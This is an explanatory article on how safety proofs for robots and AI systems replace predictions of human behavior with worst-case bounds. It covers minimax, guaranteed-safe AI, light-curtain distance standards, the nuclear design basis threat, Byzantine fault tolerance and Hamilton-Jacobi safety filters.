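# Worst-case and game-theoretic bounds on human behavior as a substitute for predicting people

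## Background: proving safety without predicting people

A behavior bound is a set of things people might do, written down in advance, that a safety proof assumes they will stay within. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a delivery robot will never run into anyone on a sidewalk. That depends partly on what pedestrians do, so the proof needs an assumption about them. The engineer could try to forecast where each person will walk. Or the engineer could assume only that nobody moves faster than, say, three meters a second, and prove that the robot avoids a collision whichever paths people take within that limit.

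Statisticians and game theorists developed the basic tools for this kind of reasoning between the 1920s and the 1950s, and robotics and AI safety researchers now use them. The hard part is choosing the set of human behaviors that the proof covers. The set must include what people actually do, or the proof does not apply to them, but it must also exclude enough that the robot can do useful work instead of standing still.

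### What the proof has to contain

In formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of designs mathematically, a proof starts from a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to verify (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*). A program called a verifier then returns yes or no, and a "no" usually comes with a counterexample, which is one run of the system that ends in failure. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) similarly calls for a world model that describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both.

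The specification can be simple. Seshia and colleagues use the example of a car that must keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves, a rule that can be written without mentioning the car's cameras or neural networks. A general definition of harm is much harder to write. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch one in which an event causes harm if the outcome is worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better one. They call this a starting point, and someone still has to supply the default and the values of the outcomes. A set of failure states, such as "the robot is touching a person", is enough to show how the method works.

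People are part of the environment model, which Seshia and colleagues consider a difficult part of verification. Verification first succeeded with systems such as device drivers, where the boundary between system and environment is narrow and clear. They note that for a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter.

### A forecast or a set

A textbook on robot planning puts the choice between two kinds of environment model in terms of what a robot's designer has to go on. LaValle (2020), in *9.2.2 Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models*, treats everything outside the robot's control as the moves of an opponent called nature. Write $L(u,\theta)$ for the cost when the robot does $u$ and nature does $\theta$. With good statistics on nature's past moves, the designer can pick the action with the lowest average cost:

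$$u^* = \arg\min_u \; E_\theta[L(u,\theta)]$$

With only the set $\Theta$ of possible moves, the designer can pick the action whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as minimax:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \; \max_{\theta \in \Theta} L(u,\theta)$$

Minimax and the average-cost rule can select different actions. In LaValle's example each side has three actions, and minimax selects the robot's first, whose cost is never more than 1. If nature plays its third action with probability 3/5 and each of the others with probability 1/5, the robot's second action is better on average, with an expected cost of −1. If nature instead plays its second action with probability 4/5, the average-cost rule also selects the robot's first action. An accurate forecast can therefore lower the expected cost, but the choice depends on the forecast. LaValle also warns against assigning equal probabilities when data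 are missing. A set of possible actions with no probabilities attached is a weaker assumption than a uniform distribution, and the two can lead to different choices.

Forecasts of human behavior can become wrong when people change how they act. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, which suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles. That estimate may no longer hold if human drivers grow used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. A behavior bound that already allowed for aggressive driving would still hold, because it never depended on how common such driving was.

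The drawback is that minimax ignores useful information. In *9.5.3 Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model*, LaValle imagines a friend who offers either one euro in cash or a check for 1,000 euros that might bounce. A minimax decision-maker takes the euro, even knowing that the friend is rich and careful with money. LaValle adds that virtually any worst-case decision could be justified by some set of probabilities that puts most of the weight on the bad outcomes. A critic can then fairly ask where those probabilities came from.

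One answer is that the calculation does not have to express a belief. Abraham Wald, the statistician who made minimax a rule for decisions under uncertainty, conceded in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the experimenter's risk. He thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it did, since the experimenter does not know nature's choice. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, an essay that separates several reasons for pessimistic assumptions, gives the example of a cryptographer who designs for an eavesdropper on every message. The cryptographer does not think anyone is usually listening, but a scheme that works against a constant eavesdropper also works in all the easier cases.

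The adversarial-human model applies the same reasoning to people by calculating what happens if a person picks whichever action within the behavior bound is worst for safety. This doesn't imply that people are hostile, but the assumption is closer to a description of those who are. If someone is searching for the one action that defeats a system, the rarity of that action among ordinary people offers little protection.

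### The form of the guarantee, and who moves first

Let $B$ be the behavior bound and $F$ the set of failure states. Let $\pi$ be the system's policy, meaning the rule that turns what it has observed so far into its next action. The guarantee reads:

$$\exists \pi \;\; \forall h \in B \;\; \forall t: \quad x_t(\pi,h) \notin F$$

In other words, a single policy avoids failure states at every time $t$ for every human behavior $h$ in the bound. The behavior $h$ can be a fixed series of movements or a way of reacting to the system.

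Swapping "there is" and "for every" gives the much weaker statement that for every human behavior, some policy would have avoided failure. It is weaker because the engineer might need to know the behavior in advance to pick the right policy.

The difference shows when a robot and a person approach each other in a corridor and each must take the north or south side. They collide if they choose the same side.

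| Who commits first | Who sees what | Best guarantee for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The robot | The person sees the robot's side | None: either side can end in a collision |
| Neither | Nobody sees anything | Collision probability of at most 1/2, by tossing a coin |
| The person | The robot sees the person's side | No collision |

Give a collision a cost of 1 and a safe pass a cost of 0. If the robot commits first, without randomizing, its guaranteed cost is $\min_u \max_v L(u,v) = 1$, where $v$ is the person's choice. If the person commits first, it is $\max_v \min_u L(u,v) = 0$. *9.3.2 Deterministic Strategies*, from the same textbook, has a short proof that the second number can never exceed the first. Let $u^*$ be the robot's minimax action and $v^*$ the choice that is best for an opponent who must commit first. Then

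$$\min_u L(u,v^*) \;\le\; L(u^*,v^*) \;\le\; \max_v L(u^*,v)$$

because a minimum over $u$ is no larger than the value at $u^*$, and a maximum over $v$ is no smaller than the value at $v^*$. Moving second, with a view of the other side's choice, never hurts.

The coin toss helps only while the person cannot see how it landed, and even then the chance of collision is one in two, which is far from "never". For decisions that repeat over time, *10.1.1 Model Definition* therefore assumes the cautious order: nature acts with knowledge of the robot's current action, while the robot has only the set of possible responses. This also covers people who are not looking, since ignoring the robot is one possible response. Engineers can sometimes change the order in the robot's favor, for example by having it stop short and wait for the person to choose a side, which moves it from the top row of the table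 to the bottom row.

### Wide enough to be true, narrow enough to be useful

The guarantee covers everything in $B$, so it covers people's actual behavior if that behavior belongs to $B$. Otherwise the system may still be safe, but the guarantee does not show it. A bound is *sound* when it contains everything people actually do in the setting. The proof therefore justifies only as much confidence in the system's safety as we have that the bound is sound.

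Dalrymple and colleagues roughly quantify this kind of doubt about the world model. If the model has a chance of at most $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each of $n$ steps, a policy proven safe in the model should stay safe in the world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. This bound falls as the number of steps grows, so even a small error chance matters a great deal for a system that runs all day. Over a thousand steps, an error chance of one in a thousand per step leaves a guarantee of only about 37%, while one in a million leaves 99.9%.

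The other fact concerns the size of the set. Write $\text{Safe}(B)$ for all the policies that avoid failure against every behavior in $B$. A policy belongs to it only if it passes against each behavior separately, so

$$B \subseteq B' \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Safe}(B') \subseteq \text{Safe}(B)$$

Adding a behavior to the set can strike policies off the list of provably safe ones. It can never put one on.

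A car five meters long is traveling at 10 meters a second. Its front is 10 meters short of a pedestrian who stands two meters to the side of its path, so the whole car will be past in 1.5 seconds. If the engineer assumes that pedestrians move at no more than one meter a second, this one needs at least two seconds to reach the car's path, and driving on is provably safe. If the engineer raises the limit to two meters a second, the pedestrian could be in front of the car after one second, so driving on is no longer provably safe and the car has to brake. If the engineer keeps the lower limit and the pedestrian breaks into a jog, the original proof contains no mistake but no longer applies, because the pedestrian is moving faster than the limit.

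Engineers call a bound or a controller *conservative* when it rules out actions that would have been safe. A bound must be wide enough to be sound, but widening it makes it more conservative. LaValle illustrates this problem with a sonar sensor that measures the distance to a wall. The specifications suggest a limit on the error, but the sonar occasionally misses its echo and reports an infinite distance. Worst-case reasoning that allows infinite errors can always conclude that the sensor is useless, but if those errors are excluded, the sensor's performance is no longer guaranteed. Seshia and colleagues expect the same problem with people and traffic, where a model that permits too much behavior is likely to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice.

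An engineer who uses a behavior bound still has to learn about people, but needs to know what nobody in the setting will do rather than what a particular person will do. That is often easier to determine, though a mistake can go unnoticed for a long time.

### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* extends this idea from robots to AI systems in general. It is a position paper that offers a research program and some worked-out definitions, but no finished system. It calls for high-assurance, quantitative safety guarantees for AI and acknowledges that the world model will often have to include people.

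They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behavior that is both highly accurate and interpretable, and they note that such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They want interpretability so that human experts can audit the world model. They therefore propose a model that is nondeterministic in the computer science sense, meaning that it specifies a set of possible behaviors for each person without assigning probabilities to them. The verifier must then check the safety specification "for each behaviour profile in this set or class", where a profile is one behavior for each person. Anyone can read and dispute a limit on walking speed, but not a neural network trained on millions of walks. They would also let a single system mix levels of rigor, with strict models of its own sensors and looser ones of its social surroundings.

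They don't specify which behaviors belong in the set. Their example of a self-driving car leans toward predicting people instead, since they expect the car's world model, which includes models of people, to be stochastic and partly learned from data. Monitors check the model's assumptions while the car drives, and backup systems rely on weaker assumptions.

An obvious objection is that the world is too complex to model well enough. They reply that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably, as the most worrying scenarios suppose, would show that accurate models are possible. This reply seems weaker for people than for machines, because a plan can work without close predictions of anyone, as a minimax plan does. A stronger reply they give is that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Seshia and colleagues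 add the practical requirement that the system should be able to monitor those assumptions efficiently as it runs.

Under the paper's formal definition, the world model returns a *set of probability distributions* over what happens next for each state and action, which also allows something between a forecast and a bare set of possibilities. Suppose an action causes a collision exactly when a pedestrian steps out. A single forecast might put that chance at 1%. A behavior bound that includes stepping out rules out the action. If the set contains distributions that put the chance anywhere from zero to 2%, the risk is at most 2%, whichever distribution in the set is correct. The engineer can then use some statistics without trusting an exact figure, but has to justify the 2% limit separately, and the guarantee is only that a collision is unlikely, not that it is impossible.

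### Where the method comes from

*Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlor Games"; von Neumann, 1928) began the mathematics by proving the minimax theorem for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and each has finitely many options. If both players may randomize, the two values that differed in the corridor become equal, and neither player gains from finding out the other's strategy. In the corridor, the common value is 1/2. Wald, who published the core of his decision theory in 1939 and connected it to games in 1945, showed that the result can fail when there are infinitely many options. In his example, both players name a whole number and the larger number wins, so whoever has to commit first loses.

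Rufus Isaacs extended game theory to moving opponents while at the RAND Corporation, a research organization then working largely for the US Air Force. He and his colleagues were studying how a missile should chase an aircraft. According to MacTutor's *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, he realized that they couldn't answer this without also asking how the aircraft should best evade. His 1951 report *Games of Pursuit* includes the problem of a driver trying to run down a pedestrian in a large empty parking lot. Safety engineers use the same mathematics, but treat the machine as the evader and the person as the pursuer. Isaacs called these contests differential games, since equations of motion govern them, and formally defined them in a RAND memorandum, *Differential Games II* (1954). He published the theory only in internal RAND papers until his book appeared in 1965, according to Breitner's *Rufus Philip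 Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*.

### The order of work

An engineer who wants to use a behavior bound chooses which human actions to guard against, then computes what the system can safely do against the worst of them. Often it can safely do very little, so the engineer needs good reasons to exclude some actions. Those reasons may come from traffic conventions, observation of the particular person, or limits on how badly people choose for themselves. Where the designer also writes the rules that people act under, as in an auction, incentives can help narrow the set of actions.

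The engineer then has to write the assumptions in a form that a computer can check, and make sure the resulting guarantee is not vacuous. A guarantee is vacuous if it is true only because its assumptions fail or because it permits no useful action. If the system can influence people, the engineer also has to ask whether running it will change the set of behaviors it assumes possible. Next, the engineer has to test the bound against real behavior. Someone will eventually act outside the bound, or leave the system with no action it can prove safe, so the engineer has to decide beforehand what the system does in those cases.

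## Choosing which human actions to guard against

An engineer who sets a bound on human behavior needs a reason to think people will stay within it, and that reason determines who might break it. Hostile people try to get past the bound. Careless people know the rule but forget to follow it. Others cannot comply, such as a child too young to read a warning sign or a worker who faints beside a machine.

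### Where a bound can come from

Physical limits make the firmest bounds. The fastest sprinters reach a little over 12 meters a second, so an engineer can assume that nobody on foot exceeds 13, whatever their intentions. The assumption fails only when something other than a person's legs moves them, such as a bicycle or a fall. But the bound is far too loose for most purposes. If we ignore acceleration, someone standing two meters from a car's path could be in front of it in 0.15 seconds, so an engineer using this bound could almost never prove it safe to drive past a pedestrian.

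A lower limit needs other support, most obviously measurement. The engineer times $n$ people and uses the fastest time as the limit. If $m$ more people arrive from the same population, each of the $n+m$ people is equally likely to be the fastest, so the chance that a newcomer beats the record is $m/(n+m)$. After 60 measurements, the chance is 1 in 61 that the next person beats the record and more than 60% that at least one of the next hundred does. These chances are higher if the newcomers are younger or in more of a hurry than the people in the sample.

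Law and custom support much narrower bounds, such as the assumption that drivers stop at red lights. Researchers have taken this approach furthest in traffic. Careless drivers break such bounds every day, and a visitor used to other rules can break one without noticing.

For hostile people, the engineer can assume a limit on their numbers, tools and weapons. That limit becomes false if they recruit more people, buy new equipment or get help from an insider. Cryptographers similarly assume a limit on an attacker's computing power. At a billion billion guesses a second, trying all $2^{128}$ keys of a common length would take about ten trillion years. An attacker could avoid that search by finding a cleverer method, or because an employee left the key in an email. Limits on equipment and computing also become outdated as tools improve.

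The last source is people's own interests. An auction designer may assume that nobody bids more than the item is worth to them. This assumption holds for bidders who understand the rules and want what the designer thinks they want, but it can fail for bidders who are confused or spiteful.

### How far a guard must stand from a machine

Factories have used behavior bounds for decades. A light curtain is a row of light beams in front of a dangerous machine, which stops when something interrupts a beam. It has to stand far enough away that nobody can reach the machine before it stops. The international standard ISO 13855 sets the distance, and its older formula was

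$$S = K \times T + C$$

Here $K$ is the speed at which a person approaches, $T$ is the time from detection until the machine is safe, and $C$ is how far a hand can get past the beams before they detect it. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) still uses this version, with $C = 8(d-14)$ for a curtain that detects objects $d$ millimeters wide.

The current edition is the third, from November 2024. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives its formula as

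$$S = (K \times T) + D_{DS} + Z$$

The term $D_{DS}$ replaces $C$ and, according to the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation, now depends on whether someone could reach over, through or under the beams. $Z$ is an extra allowance for factors such as measurement error and weakening brakes. $K$ is 2,000 millimeters a second for hands and arms and 1,600 for walking. If using 2,000 gives a distance above 500 millimeters, the engineer may use 1,600 instead, as long as the resulting distance is at least 500.

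For example, suppose a press needs 0.3 seconds to stop and is behind a curtain that detects objects 30 millimeters wide. The older formula for $C$ gives 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 millimeters. If the engineer uses that for $D_{DS}$ and sets $Z$ to zero, the distance at the hand speed is 600 + 128 = 728 millimeters. Because that is above 500, the engineer may use the walking speed instead, which gives 480 + 128 = 608 millimeters.

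The proof for that curtain covers anyone who takes at least 0.3 seconds to cross the last 480 millimeters. Someone running at four meters a second could cross them in 0.12 seconds and reach the press while it was still moving. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) explicitly excludes running, jumping and falling from its scope, and covers only people aged 14 and older. A worker who trips is therefore outside the bound, even without being hostile or careless. ISO defends the speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience", so they rest on observation rather than on any limit of the body.

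The evidence for a supposed human limit can be weak, as a related American figure shows. Many presses start only when the operator pushes two buttons at once, one with each hand, but the operator may then reach back in to straighten a part. US workplace rules therefore set the buttons' distance from the press by assuming that a hand moves at no more than 1.6 meters a second. Garnett, Davis and colleagues, in *Evaluating the OSHA hand speed constant for stamping press applications* (2018), trace this figure to an experiment with five men that Löbl published in 1935. The fastest man reached 1.58 meters a second, which Löbl took to be about the most a human could manage.

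Later measurements were well above that figure. In 1987, researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) timed 60 machine operators and concluded that protecting all of them would require a limit of 3.0 meters a second. NIOSH warned that the existing rules did not adequately protect every press operator, especially young men. Garnett and colleagues tested 60 students and found that 1.6 meters a second covered more than 95% of them when the buttons were at waist height, but fewer than 10% when the buttons were at shoulder height.

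Raising the limit is hard, as Jensen explains in *Two-Hand Actuator Placement for Power Press Operation*. At 3.0 meters a second, the buttons would be so far away that operators would have to lean forward on every cycle, and some with shorter arms could not reach the press at all. Jensen reanalyzed all the reaches from the 1987 study and suggested that standard-setters could choose a share of reaches to protect. Covering 95% of them takes a limit of 2.14 meters a second for the upper buttons and 1.88 for the lower. The fastest reaches were 3.16 and 3.63 meters a second, so even the limit meant to protect everyone was too low. A 95% limit may be a sensible compromise, but it cannot support a proof that covers every reach.

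The machine's own movement also matters. A robot that walks toward the curtain at one meter a second and takes 0.3 seconds to stop can travel up to 300 millimeters in that time, and the 2024 edition adds a term for this distance. A humanoid robot's stopping time also depends on how it balances and where it is in its stride, so the humanoid study uses the longest stopping time measured and restricts the robot's speed and route.

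### The attackers a nuclear plant must withstand

Nuclear regulators plan for deliberate attacks by writing a *design basis threat*, which describes the attack that a plant must be able to withstand, including the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued its first in the late 1970s and revised it in April 2003, after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed that revision in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006).

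The design basis threat has always been smaller than the largest possible attack. Since 1967, NRC rules have excused plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States". Officials said they wrote that provision with a Cuban attack on Florida in mind. The commissioners also left defense against airborne attacks mainly to the federal government.

NRC staff began with the weapons and tactics terrorists had already used, and considered who had used each one, where, how often and against what kind of target. They gave less weight to a weapon seen only in a civil war, because attackers in the United States would find it harder to prepare unnoticed. They set the number of attackers within the size range of most known terrorist cells, and rejected a larger number partly because the authorities would be more likely to detect a bigger group.

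In January 2003 the staff sent a draft to the nuclear industry, among others. The industry's trade group objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, saying that a bomb that large was unlikely and that some plants lacked the land to keep it far enough away. It also objected to several weapons, one of which it said would cost $1 million to $7 million per site to defend against, plus up to $2 million a year. The staff then reduced the bomb to the size the industry had proposed and dropped a number of the weapons. The commissioners removed two more that the staff had recommended, one that had turned up in weapons caches inside the United States and one that had appeared in captured terrorist training videos.

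GAO found the process generally logical and well defined, but could not tell how much the result reflected the threat and how much it reflected what the NRC thought plants could reasonably defend against. It accepted that commissioners may consider what is reasonable for a private security force, but wanted them to write down their criteria. It also wanted a separate office to handle industry comments, to insulate the threat analysts from them.

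NRC officials said that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of which defenses were reasonable, not from industry objections. In its formal reply, the NRC said it had consulted industry during the analysis to save time after the attacks, and had since gone back to doing the analysis and the consultation one after the other. It argued that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners, who had already explained their decisions in their voting record. It neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations.

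GAO has the better argument about criteria. Commissioners may decide that a plant should not have to pay for defenses against some weapon. But if they delete the weapon from the design basis threat, a later reader cannot tell whether attackers lack it or the plant is unprotected against it. Mock attacks won't show which is true, because the mock attackers normally use only what the design basis threat allows.

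### The worst case that planners consider reasonable

British planners use a *reasonable worst-case scenario* for each entry in the National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment of threats to the country. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines it as the "worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes". The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that these extremes are excluded so that organizations can plan proportionately. As with the design basis threat, the cost of preparing helps determine what counts as the reasonable worst case.

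Experts use intelligence, data and historical precedent to judge which version of a risk is plausible. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published internal guidance for an earlier edition of the assessment. To include a risk, the guidance generally requires evidence that it has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in the next year. An attack can qualify without meeting that cutoff if there is credible evidence that someone has the intent and capability to carry it out and that the country is vulnerable. This second test makes sense because hostile people can choose an attack that planners dismissed as rare.

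If planners discard a thousand risks that each fall just below the cutoff, the chance that at least one occurs could still be close to 1% a year. The cutoff is also easy to get wrong. The same guidance also prints it as 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million.

The Covid-19 pandemic exposed a different weakness in UK planning. A briefing quoted in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year, with 750,000 deaths in the reasonable worst case. But the inquiry found that planners had relied too much on that one scenario and had planned to cope with a disease rather than prevent its spread, according to a summary by NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service organizations. The inquiry recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios.

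One scenario can represent all the behavior within a bound only if every system that withstands that scenario also withstands the rest. Severity alone doesn't guarantee this. For example, a light curtain placed far enough from a machine to stop it before the fastest adult reaches it may still miss a slow child who crawls underneath.

### Limiting how many people misbehave

A designer can also assume that only a limited number of people will misbehave, but that those people may do anything. Computer scientists call this Byzantine fault tolerance, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals with traitors among them. The faulty participants may lie, stay silent, tell different people different things or work together. The designer doesn't need to know whether they are hostile, careless or incapable.

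Suppose $n$ clerks keep copies of a ledger and at most $f$ of them are faulty. A payment becomes final when enough clerks confirm it. The system can't wait for more than $n-f$ confirmations, because the faulty clerks might never answer. Now suppose someone tries to spend the same money twice. Each payment would need $n-f$ confirmations, and two groups of that size share at least $n-2f$ clerks. If the shared clerks always include an honest one, the fraud fails, because an honest clerk will not confirm both payments. This requires

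$$n - 2f \ge f + 1, \quad \text{or} \quad n \ge 3f + 1$$

When one of four clerks is faulty, each payment needs three confirmations. Any two groups of three then share at least two clerks, at least one of whom must be honest. If there are only three clerks and each payment needs two confirmations, two groups may share just one clerk, who may be the liar. Requiring all three to confirm would prevent the fraud, but then one silent clerk could block every payment.

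The theorem holds even if the faulty clerks conspire. Independence still matters, because the designer has to justify the claim that no more than $f$ clerks are faulty. If each clerk is faulty with probability 1%, independently of the others, the chance of two or more among four is about 0.06%. With seven clerks the system tolerates two, and the chance of three or more is about 0.003%. But if there is also a 0.5% chance that a single manager pressures all the clerks into approving a false payment, the chance of too many faulty clerks is about 0.56% with four clerks and 0.50% with seven, so hiring three more clerks reduces the risk very little.

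The NRC staff similarly concluded that several cells like those of September 11 would not necessarily target a single plant. Congress later told the NRC to consider large, coordinated teams. The Congressional Research Service (2006) reported that the proposed new rule would assume that attackers could operate as one or more teams and enter from several points.

### Writing the assumption down

The table compares the sources of a bound by what makes each one false and who is likely to break it.

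| Source of the bound | What makes it false | Hostile people | Careless people | Incapable people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | A vehicle, a push or a fall | Only with equipment | Rarely | If they fall |
| Attackers' numbers and equipment | New recruits, new weapons, inside help | Yes | Only by helping attackers unwittingly | Only by helping attackers unwittingly |
| Computing power | A better method, a faster machine, a stolen key | Yes, with enough resources | By leaking a key | By leaking a key |
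| Law and custom | Ordinary rule-breaking, different local habits | Yes | Often | Yes, if they don't know the rule |
| Observed extremes | Someone unlike the people measured | Yes, by trying harder | Yes, when hurrying | Yes, if the sample left them out |
| Incentives | Unexpected goals, misunderstood rules | Yes, if they want to do harm | Yes | Yes |
| Number of people who misbehave | A cause that affects many at once | Yes, by recruiting others | Yes, if many make the same mistake | Yes, if many lack the same skill |

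A good rule is to write the assumption so that a stranger with a recording of events could tell whether anyone had broken it. "Workers behave reasonably near the press" fails this test. For the press with the light curtain, an engineer could write:

> Nobody under 14 enters the press room. After the curtain detects a person, no part of their body reaches the press, 480 millimeters away, in less than 0.3 seconds. This limit is based on the approach speed in ISO 13855:2024. It does not account for running because a barrier leaves no room for a run-up. The curtain does not protect against falls, a risk the plant's safety manager has accepted. A camera records every approach.

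People who doubt the barrier can inspect it, and they know whom to ask if they think the plant should guard against falls.

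## Computing safe robot actions against an adversarial person

After setting a bound on human behavior, the engineer has to work out which actions are safe for any behavior within it. One formula was enough for a press behind a light curtain, because the press can only stop. A mobile robot can also turn or back away, and people can change direction in response. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, which builds on Isaacs's differential games, is a method for computing every state from which a robot can avoid failure, whatever a person does within the bound.

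### Setting up the game

The engineer first chooses a state $x$, a list of numbers that describes the robot and the person together at one moment. For a robot driving straight toward someone, two numbers are enough: the gap $g$ between them and the robot's speed $v$. An equation of motion then gives the rate at which the state changes:

$$\dot{x} = f(x,u,d), \qquad u \in U, \; d \in D$$

Here $u$ is the robot's control, such as its braking, and $d$ is the person's, such as their walking speed. The behavior bound is the set $D$ of values that $d$ can take. Control engineers call $d$ a disturbance because they model the person as they would model wind, and they assume that $d$ always takes the value in $D$ that is worst for safety.

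In the braking example, the robot can slow down at up to $b$ and speed up at up to $a$, while the person can approach or retreat at up to $w$:

$$\dot{g} = -v - d, \qquad \dot{v} = u, \qquad -b \le u \le a, \qquad -w \le d \le w$$

The engineer also needs a margin function $\ell(x)$, which is positive outside the failure set, zero on its edge and negative inside. The margin is usually a distance. In the example, failure means contact while the robot is still moving, so the margin is the gap $g$ and the game ends when the robot stops. Roboticists call avoiding such contact passive safety. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) gives machine-checked proofs for robots among moving obstacles, and includes the caveat that a passively safe robot may still stop where someone will run into it.

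In the game, the robot tries to keep the smallest margin of the whole encounter as large as possible, and the person tries to make it as small as possible. The value function is the result when both play optimally:

$$V(x) = \min_{\delta} \; \max_{u(\cdot)} \; \min_{t} \; \ell(x(t))$$

The symbol $\delta$ stands for the person's strategy, a rule for responding to the robot. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) requires this rule to be non-anticipative, so the person can respond to what the robot has done and is doing now, but not to what it will do later. This keeps the same cautious order of moves as before, in which the person chooses second at every instant.

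The safe set consists of the states where $V(x)$ is positive, from which the robot can avoid failure against every strategy the person might use. Where $V(x)$ is negative, the person has a strategy that forces failure whatever the robot does. Hirsch and colleagues assume that $U$ and $D$ are closed and bounded. The bound on $D$ is essential for safety among people, because no gap would be large enough if a person could move arbitrarily fast.

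### Solving it backward

Nobody can try every pair of strategies, but the value function obeys a rule that makes this unnecessary. Divide time into short steps and write $x'$ for the state one step after $x$. Then

$$V(x) = \min\Big\{ \ell(x), \; \max_{u \in U} \min_{d \in D} V(x') \Big\}$$

The smallest margin from now on is the smaller of the current margin and the best one the robot can secure from the next state. A computer can start by setting $V = \ell$ everywhere and then apply the right-hand side repeatedly. After $n$ passes, $V$ accounts for $n$ steps of play. No pass can raise the values. If a pass changes nothing, $V$ is a fixed point and holds for encounters of any length.

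As the steps shrink toward zero, the rule becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

$$\min\Big\{ \ell(x) - V(x), \; \max_{u \in U} \min_{d \in D} \nabla V(x) \cdot f(x,u,d) \Big\} = 0$$

The gradient $\nabla V$ holds the slope of $V$ in each direction, so $\nabla V \cdot f$ is the rate at which $V$ changes as the robot and the person move. Either the smallest margin is the current one, or $V$ stays constant as long as the robot and the person both play optimally. $V$ falls if the robot makes a mistake and can rise if the person does anything other than the worst-case action. For an encounter with a fixed end, the equation has an extra term for the time remaining.

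### A robot that brakes for a person

The braking example has a solution that fits on one line. A robot at speed $v$ takes $v/b$ seconds to stop and travels $v^2/(2b)$ in that time, while the person covers at most $wv/b$. Subtracting both from the gap gives

$$V(g,v) = g - \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{wv}{b}$$

To check this against the equation, note that $V$ rises by one for each meter of gap and changes at a rate of $-(v+w)/b$ with the robot's speed. The second term of the equation is then

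$$\max_{u} \min_{d} \Big[ -v - d - \frac{v+w}{b}\,u \Big]$$

The robot does best by braking fully, which adds $v+w$. The worst the person can do is approach at full speed, which makes the remaining terms sum to $-v-w$. The total is zero, as the equation requires. Unlike in the corridor, it doesn't matter who chooses first, because $u$ and $d$ appear in separate terms, so neither side's best choice depends on the other's.

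Suppose the robot moves at 1.5 meters a second and brakes at 3 meters per second squared. The table shows the gap it needs at that speed and the fastest it could safely go with a gap of one meter.

| Person's top approach speed | Gap needed at 1.5 m/s | Fastest safe speed at a 1 m gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s (standing still) | 0.375 m | 2.45 m/s |
| 1 m/s | 0.875 m | 1.65 m/s |
| 2 m/s | 1.375 m | 1.16 m/s |

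The term $wv/b$ is the person's speed times the stopping time, like $K \times T$ in the light-curtain formula. The *price of robustness* is the performance given up for a guarantee that covers all behavior within the bound. Here, widening the bound from 1 to 2 meters a second slows the robot by about half a meter a second at a gap of one meter.

The step-by-step rule gives the same value for the starting state as the formula. Suppose each step lasts a quarter of a second, the gap is one meter, the robot is moving at 1.5 meters a second, and the person can approach at 1 meter a second. If the robot brakes for one step, the gap shrinks to 0.469 meters at worst and its speed drops to 0.75 meters a second, a state with a value of 0.125. If it holds its speed, the gap shrinks to 0.375 meters at worst and the value is −0.5. The robot therefore brakes, and the starting state gets the larger value,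 0.125. Holding speed would not cause contact during that step, but it would make contact unavoidable if the person kept approaching.

### From the safe set to a safety filter

A *safety filter* lets a system act freely unless an action would take it out of the safe set, in which case the filter substitutes a safe action. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a unified account of the field, describes two parts, a monitor that checks each command and a mechanism that replaces unsafe ones. The commands can come from any source, including a neural network that nobody understands. In *Safety with Agency* (2025), they come from a human racing driver, and the filter changes the driver's inputs as little as it can. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes similar filters for chatbots.

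Suppose the robot above is set to travel at 1.5 meters a second, and its filter checks four times a second. At a gap of two meters, one more step at full speed leaves at least 1.375 meters. That state has a value of 0.5, so the filter allows the step. If the person approaches at 1 meter a second, another step would bring the value down to −0.125, so the filter brakes and the robot stops half a meter from the person. If the person stands still, the gap at the second check is 1.625 meters, so the filter allows another step at full speed and brakes at a gap of 1.25 meters. It brakes later in this case because each check starts from the measured gap, although it still uses the worst case for the person's next move.

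A filter that checked continuously could wait until the gap was 0.875 meters. Any delay $\tau$ between seeing the person and braking adds $(v+w)\tau$ to the gap required, which is half a meter for a delay of 0.2 seconds. If the filter's estimate of the gap is out of date, the robot may already have left the safe set. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, lists three requirements for a working filter: fresh estimates of the state, meeting control deadlines, and a feasible safe action.

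Braking at the last possible moment is also uncomfortable. A *control barrier function* avoids this by limiting how fast the robot may approach the boundary of the safe set, and the limit tightens as the robot gets closer. The filter then picks the allowed command nearest to the robot's original command. This is quick to compute, but someone first has to find a valid barrier function.

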